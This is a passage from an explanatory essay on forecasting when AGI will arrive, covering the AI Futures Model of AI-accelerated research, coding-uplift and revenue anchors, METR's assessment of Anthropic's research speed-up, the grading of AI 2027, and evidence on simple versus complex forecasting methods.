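A forecaster who accepted the 80% interval for efficiency and was certain of everything else could defend any five-year probability from 35% to 98%.

Multiplying compute by efficiency may also be a mistake, because the two may not be independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than a hundredfold at small scales. Their experiments suggest that much of the rest comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The estimate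 for larger runs is less certain, because it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that better training data probably explains a large part of measured progress, and that part could continue without more compute.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress both directly and by reducing those gains. Suppose growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency growth slowed in proportion, from threefold to 1.9-fold. The chance of AGI within five years would be 17%, compared with 28% if only compute growth slowed.

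## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Once AI can do part of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends only on money, chips and human researchers. Davidson's 2023 model included this feedback. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, represents it in more detail for research on AI software. In that model, chips and data centres follow a fixed forecast, and AI does not speed up their growth.

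### How the model works

Like the models in the previous section, this model measures ability by effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* outlines its other parts, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gave the equations in a comment on it.

As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and human programmers move to the tasks it can't yet do. Extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. If AI does a share f of the tasks at negligible cost, the model's default settings multiply total coding labour by (1 − f)^(−1.5), which is 2.8 when AI does half the tasks and 32 when it does 90%. Doubling the number of programmers less than doubles the speed of a project, so the model takes the square root of this multiplier. Coding is then 1.7 times as fast at 50% and 5.6 times as fast at 90%.

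Faster coding helps research by letting a company run more experiments, but experiments also need compute. The model treats coding and compute as partial substitutes, so research output has a ceiling no matter how fast coding gets. The ceiling is one of the least certain numbers in the model, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the rate without AI. With the other settings at their medians, making coding ten times faster multiplies experimental output by 1.2 if the ceiling is 2, and by 3.3 if it is 201.

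The remaining ingredient is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it has overtaken. Research effort is taste multiplied by experimental output, and it improves algorithmic efficiency, S, at the rate

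dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

where β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The growth rate of S is therefore research effort divided by S^β. If AI doubled research effort once and for all, software would at first improve twice as fast. It would also use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth would gradually fall back to its old rate. A lasting acceleration needs research effort that keeps growing faster than before.

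Taste could supply that growth after AI has taken over all the research. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste and the company gets no more compute, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and progress from taste alone slows down. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, m is larger than β, and progress accelerates until it approaches physical limits.

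There is little direct evidence about research taste. Lifland chose settings based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. Kwa noted that, under the formula, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has ideas 50 times as good, and did not know whether that was right. Another commenter argued that taste comes from seeing how experiments turn out and becomes outdated as a field changes. If so, taste would depend on how many experiments a company had run as well as on how capable its AI was.

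### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To forecast when that will happen, the group has to estimate how much effective compute it requires. The original version converted the trend in METR's time horizons over time into a trend against effective compute, then extended that trend to a threshold.

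That threshold is hard to estimate. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median estimate was a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, while Lifland's was about 125 years. The gap between them is 5.4 doublings, which would take nearly two years at one doubling every four months. Kwa called both figures "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and taste become the bottleneck.

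Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, became their preferred measure. It is linked more directly to the Automated Coder, because the model itself implies how large the uplift would be by the time the Automated Coder arrives.

They relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score mentioned earlier. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and assume it will grow five- to sevenfold a year.

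The industry's total is hard to extrapolate because its growth can speed up even when no single company's does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which grows faster than OpenAI, became a larger part of the total.

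### The uplift calculation

Uplift also allows a forecast simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a requirement of 20, and a doubling time of five months. The number of doublings needed is

log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 = 4.25

which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the calculation would be log₂(19/0.2) = 6.57 doublings, or 33 months.

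| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

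The requirement matters least of the three inputs here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters much more, which is awkward because it should be the easiest of the three to measure.

In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. Part of the jump came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

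A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The surveys have the opposite problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* asked what question Anthropic had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering it.

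If employees always overstate the benefit by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. For example, if the true value of uplift minus 1 is a third of what they report, a reported uplift of 4 means a true uplift of 2, and the Automated Coder arrives eight months later than the survey implies. If employees have exaggerated more as enthusiasm for AI has grown, the doubling time is wrong too.

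Kwa (2026) tried to avoid surveys by using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, and standard economic assumptions, Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with this conclusion. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful because people ask for a lot of low-value code once it takes almost no effort to produce.

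### Agreement between the anchors

The three anchors gave similar dates in August 2026. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance. He was struck that the anchors had agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident in the forecast.

The agreement between the anchors deserves some weight, since they could easily have been years apart. But the anchors are not statistically independent. All three feed into the same model, with the same compute forecasts and research equations, and the same person chose the inputs for each. The group acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing uplift inputs.

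Averaging three estimates with equally large errors cuts the typical error by 42% if the errors are unrelated, but by only 7% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8.

The anchors also agree only when one person makes all the guesses. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles, in the same order, were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, a range of 40 years, even though the three had built the same model and discussed the same evidence.

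### Sensitivity to the horizon trend

Before the group added the other anchors, the model's forecast depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. In the model's median setting, it does. One commenter on the EA Forum made every doubling equally hard, which is arguably what recent data show, and the forecast for the Automated Coder moved more than a decade later, to 2042. When Kokotajlo tried the same change with his own settings in December 2025, the date moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with a four-month doubling time. The effect of this disputed assumption therefore depends on the other inputs.

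Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer the accelerating curve because of the earlier argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. A commenter on their December post raised the good objection that this argument concerns how horizons relate to ability. It doesn't show that ability will grow faster, or that automating coding takes less effective compute than Kokotajlo and Lifland would otherwise have thought. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much ability a very long horizon requires, and switching to uplift was a better answer.

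Another commenter questioned whether to use effective compute at all. In semiconductors, a straight line fitted past progress better when plotted against the date than against investment, so someone who modelled the inputs in 1990 might have done worse than someone who simply extended the trend. Someone replied by citing a study of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than the date did. The two methods are hard to tell apart when inputs grow steadily, as they did in most of those cases.

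METR tried to address the model's sensitivity differently, with a simpler model that has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents the model, argues that complex models are harder to understand and more likely to fit noise.

A model with few parameters is easier to understand, but it can leave out real uncertainty. One reader thought METR's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040, and doubted that forecasters could measure uplift more precisely than horizons.

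### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The AI Futures Project had already published a timelines model in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*. That June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it. One of the main objections was again to the accelerating curve, to which Lifland had given a 45% probability. titotal argued that the project had offered little justification for the curve's shape and that the curve fitted earlier data badly.

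The curve also made the forecast oddly insensitive to what AI could already do. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, getting from a 4-hour horizon to a working month takes 19 months. Getting there from 15 milliseconds, about a millionth as long, takes 42 months. The weaker system is less than two years behind on this curve, but would be more than seven years behind with a constant doubling time. When a commenter ran a similar comparison in the group's own code, changing the starting horizon a millionfold barely affected the dates.

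Lifland replied that acceleration was still plausible and that the "least bad model" available was worth publishing. Publishing it showed how the group had reached its dates, let critics such as titotal find the faults, and gave others something to build on. Lifland conceded that anyone who ruled out built-in acceleration should think superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely.

The December 2025 rebuild supported titotal's general complaint, although the accelerating curve stayed. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years as follows:

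- about two years from giving partial automation a smaller effect on research
- about one year from slower forecasts of compute and staff
- about one year from counting experiment compute as an input
- about one year from new estimates of other parameters, mostly for time horizons.

The old model assumed that a constant speed-up in research would make software improve faster forever, which ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The group hadn't realised it was making this assumption. The old code also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Most of the five-year change therefore came from correcting and extending the model, and relatively little came from developments in AI since April.

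### A year of revised forecasts

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | no forecast | remodelling |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | no forecast | new data |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | new anchors and new data |
| November 2026 | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

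The dates up to August are medians for the Automated Coder. The last row is for a later milestone, when AI alone can do all of a company's AI research, so the change in November was larger than it appears in the table. Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone went from 2031 in December 2025 to the end of 2028 in August, and then to 2027.

The April revision came mainly from data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's enlarged task set and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Part of the change was still a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

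In August the group changed its methods more than its dates. Besides adding the new anchors, it began to simulate the time it takes to train a new model with improved algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Based on unpublished tests, it also raised its estimates of how quickly AI's research taste was improving.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

November's change came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Their conclusion covers well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for messier work.

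Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Scores on the main published measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

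Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Internal models since then make that reading much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

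METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life" there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

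Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms.

Readers can see the benchmark trend behind the twofold figure and how much it depends on the analysis, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. METR took no payment, and a colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed the work of a team member who had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

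### From a doubled pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 80% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, a form of Bayesian updating, and compared the results with several simpler forecasts.

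| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by employees | mid-2028 |

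The February date is the least convincing of these. If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's structure may be wrong, and the few runs that match the outcome may do so for the wrong reasons. The date is later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than is typical of the runs that match only the November figure. The group looked for an explanation of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

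Filtering at exactly 1.7 also does not account for the width of METR's range. AI accounts for a factor of 1.23 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and a factor of 2.4 if it is three times as fast. The analysis of all developers put the overall speedup at 1.4, which implies a factor of 1.31 for AI. That is about the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, so someone who trusts that analysis most has little reason to revise their forecast.

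Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a twofold acceleration in AI progress would be so important. Progress comes from both training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Better software in turn depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If these two inputs matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of the speedup in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes that speedup to be two- to threefold, which requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour productivity. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because new ideas have also become harder to find during the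 months of faster progress.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But that estimate starts from METR's twofold figure and squares part of it, so a small error in the figure causes a large error in the estimate. If labour matters less than compute, the required gain would be larger than tenfold.

The November update forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reads the same evidence slightly more cautiously. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

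### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, whose work with Sevilla on Laplace's rule appeared earlier, has much longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

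Erdil set out the main argument for long timelines in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. A company with millions of AI researchers but no more chips than before would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Research staff and compute grew together in the past, so the fast software progress of that period doesn't show what extra researchers could achieve without extra compute. Erdil also expected that AI would need abilities it still lacked, and that acquiring them would take much more compute.

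In the AI Futures Model, Erdil's argument amounts to a claim about the ceiling on research output. With a ceiling near 2, faster coding alone could never make software improve 2.5 times as fast, the low end of what Cotra infers for a doubled pace. If METR is right to attribute the acceleration to AI, its assessment is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the argument. It is much weaker evidence against a ceiling of 5 or 10, which would allow the current acceleration but keep it from growing much further.

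Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 also comes from the difference in milestones. AI could take over the research at a software company many years before it could do all the work in hospitals, factories and courts. So Erdil's median for full automation doesn't directly contradict a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though the 20% figure shows a real disagreement about the next two years.

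### Allowances for error and for a slowdown

All the authors adjust their model's output before reporting a forecast. Lifland's adjustment in December 2025, described earlier, also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. It was based on experience with the earlier model, which had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland had published 2030 instead, and the later date had come to look more accurate. The new adjustment was smaller because the group had tested the new model better.

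Kokotajlo pushed every milestone back by a year and widened the distribution in both directions, giving about a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. His intuition favoured earlier dates than the model's, but he mostly deferred to the model. In August 2026 Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%, and also cut the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

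These numbers are judgements, and the authors present them that way. Lifland reasoned that unknown problems usually cause delays, which is true of most large projects. In November 2026, however, the model turned out to have underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Kokotajlo's wider range gives some protection against that kind of error, but an allowance that only moves dates later gives none.

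Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. The group's earlier documents implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none. Small differences between the older and newer medians may therefore reflect this clarification.

A forecast of what will actually happen also has to include the chance of a slowdown. For example, suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance to a slowdown strict enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

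## How the methods have performed

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, because it has not arrived and most of the forecast dates are in the future. But the people who made them have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical breakthroughs, and enough of the dates for those forecasts have passed to compare them with what happened.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts for the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

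Todd also scored personal forecasts, most of them made in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
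| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | solution published in September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the errors, both relevant to trend extrapolation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. Todd had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, although on a hard test a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

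The panel seems to have made the same mistake in forecasting METR's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the round that began on 20 April 2026, the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Doubling every seven months, METR's original rate, would give 3.5 hours, while doubling every four months, the rate METR had reported in January, would give 6.4. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but their answers match the older trend. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

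The worst miss was in mathematics. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open questions. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast is harder to fault because 2026 falls within its window, but at a constant hazard from mid-2025, it implies only about a 7% chance by September 2026. Todd had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

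Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Two larger exercises

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so exercises whose questions were set in advance are a useful comparison. In one such survey, 421 people forecast AI's progress over 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, reports the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

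| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
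| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were almost exact on two of the benchmarks and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Their largest underestimate among the benchmarks was on Cybench, where some argued in their written reasons only that the test was hard and did not extend the trend. On revenue, many did extend a trend, of two- to threefold growth a year, but revenue then grew 4.8-fold. They were also given an outdated starting figure, but even threefold growth from the correct one would have reached only $19 billion.

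These respondents forecast FrontierMath results far more accurately than Todd did later in the same year, even though Todd's forecast for 2026 was already higher than most of the panel's. Within the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later, so the respondents' short timelines probably don't explain their accuracy.

The other exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, came from outside the circle of AI timelines specialists. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled so far.

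| AI outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |
| Average | 25% | 10% |

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. They were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Assuming that technology generally arrives late would have improved those forecasts but made the ones about AI worse.

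The tournament also compared participants with simple formulas. The typical participant did not beat the formula that assumed no change or the one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. This is the most direct evidence available for simple methods in a contest that included AI. It is weaker than it looks because the formulas benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that barely moved, and questions about AI benchmarks are of neither kind.

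### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions with dates for its writers to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario. If something that takes eight months in the scenario takes twelve in reality, its pace is 67%. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

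Part of that rise came from new data, but the list of predictions had also changed. The August grading dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The benchmark predictions included one of the scenario's clearest misses, a predicted score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best model reached 74.5%.

The averaging method mattered just as much. In February, weighting each category of prediction equally put the pace at 58% to 66%, while weighting each individual prediction equally put it at 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The writers preferred to weight categories equally because they were less sure what a given amount of compute would achieve than how much compute there would be. That is sensible, but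 "equal weight" again depends on how one divides the list.

Individual results also need interpretation:

- METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic's was around $65 billion, when the scenario had $38 billion for the largest company.
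- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- Coding uplift had the very low score of 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the starting point in April 2025. Uplift is also partly a guess, since nobody can observe it directly.

The scenario reaches full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would take 23 months, until March 2027. At 70% it would take 30 months, until October 2027, and at 58% it would take 36 months, until spring 2028. Reasonable choices about what to count therefore move the date by about a year. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in February the group expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the explosive phase by a further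 six months to a year.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favorable than the February grading. It found that everything the scenario had predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress therefore took six months, a pace of about 83%, although these were the easiest predictions to check.

The scenario has done well for something so specific, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. But a forecaster could have produced most of the graded numbers by extending trends in benchmarks, spending and revenue. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI systems doing research will speed up progress enormously during 2027, and grades for 2025 and early 2026 hardly test that. A good grade also doesn't show that the model behind the scenario is sound, and the group later found serious mistakes in it.

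### Simple and complex methods in other fields

Few forecasts about AI have been scored, so people often appeal to evidence from other fields, where simple methods have a good record. In the M competitions, named after the statistician Spyros Makridakis, entrants forecast thousands of real time series, such as sales figures and economic statistics. The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series. Elaborate statistical methods did no better overall than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

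Later competitions showed that complex methods can win, given a lot of data and skill. In the fourth, in 2018, the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and beat the standard benchmark by nearly 10%, while entries that used only machine learning did poorly. In the fifth, in 2020, machine-learning methods won at forecasting Walmart sales, with errors more than 20% smaller than those of the best simple benchmark, but only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark.

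Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed the wider evidence on simple and complex forecasting methods in 2015. They counted a method as simple if the people using its forecasts could understand how it worked. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the 32 papers they reviewed, which contained 97 comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complexity increased errors by 27% on average.

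By their definition, the three-number uplift calculation is simple and the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, is not. The evidence for simple methods is a reason to distrust extra parameters that have no data behind them, but it comes mostly from series with many past values and from forecasts only a few steps ahead, of a quantity that forecasters had already measured. Forecasting a date for AGI requires extrapolating much further and guessing which threshold matters. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Laplace's rule is about as simple as a method can be, and its forecast for the 1950s was absurd.

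In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo drew on a different kind of evidence, Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum. The team's members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, had just given an optimistic estimate himself when he recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Its members' underestimate is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows how long similar projects took.

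The planning fallacy fits Todd's finding that work company leaders promised in six months could take up to 18. It doesn't explain the superforecasters' errors, because they were judging other people's projects and overestimated how long those would take. The usual remedy, comparing a project with similar past ones, is also hard to apply to AGI. The curriculum expert knew of many similar teams and how they had turned out, whereas Davidson's most informative reference class contains 11 technologies and leaves out the failures.

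### The dispute over the "outside view"

Kahneman and Lovallo recommended what they called the outside view, which "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and relies on statistics from similar cases. A forecaster who takes the inside view uses the details of the case to predict how it will unfold.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson took an outside view of advanced AI, treating it as the next jump in economic growth rates after farming and industry. Each of those had sped up growth by a factor of roughly 60 to 250. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so another such jump would cut the doubling time to between three and 13 weeks. An outside view is therefore not necessarily cautious. Hanson also expected the change to spread across the whole economy, as the earlier ones had, rather than come from a single project that raced ahead of everyone else.

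Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as when students estimate how long their next essay will take. He argued that an AI that improves its own design has no such predecessors. Since anyone can pick the past events that suit their conclusion, he thought the argument had to be about causes. He was right on this point, because two or three economic transitions are a very small sample. But his objection shows only that Hanson's evidence was weak. It gives no reason to trust a particular causal explanation, and nobody had tested Yudkowsky's either.

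By 2021 people were using the term "outside view" for much more than it originally meant. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists the things people call by that name: reference classes, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to experts or markets, priors based on intuition, and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. Cotra's compute model appears both on that list and on the corresponding list for "inside view". Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

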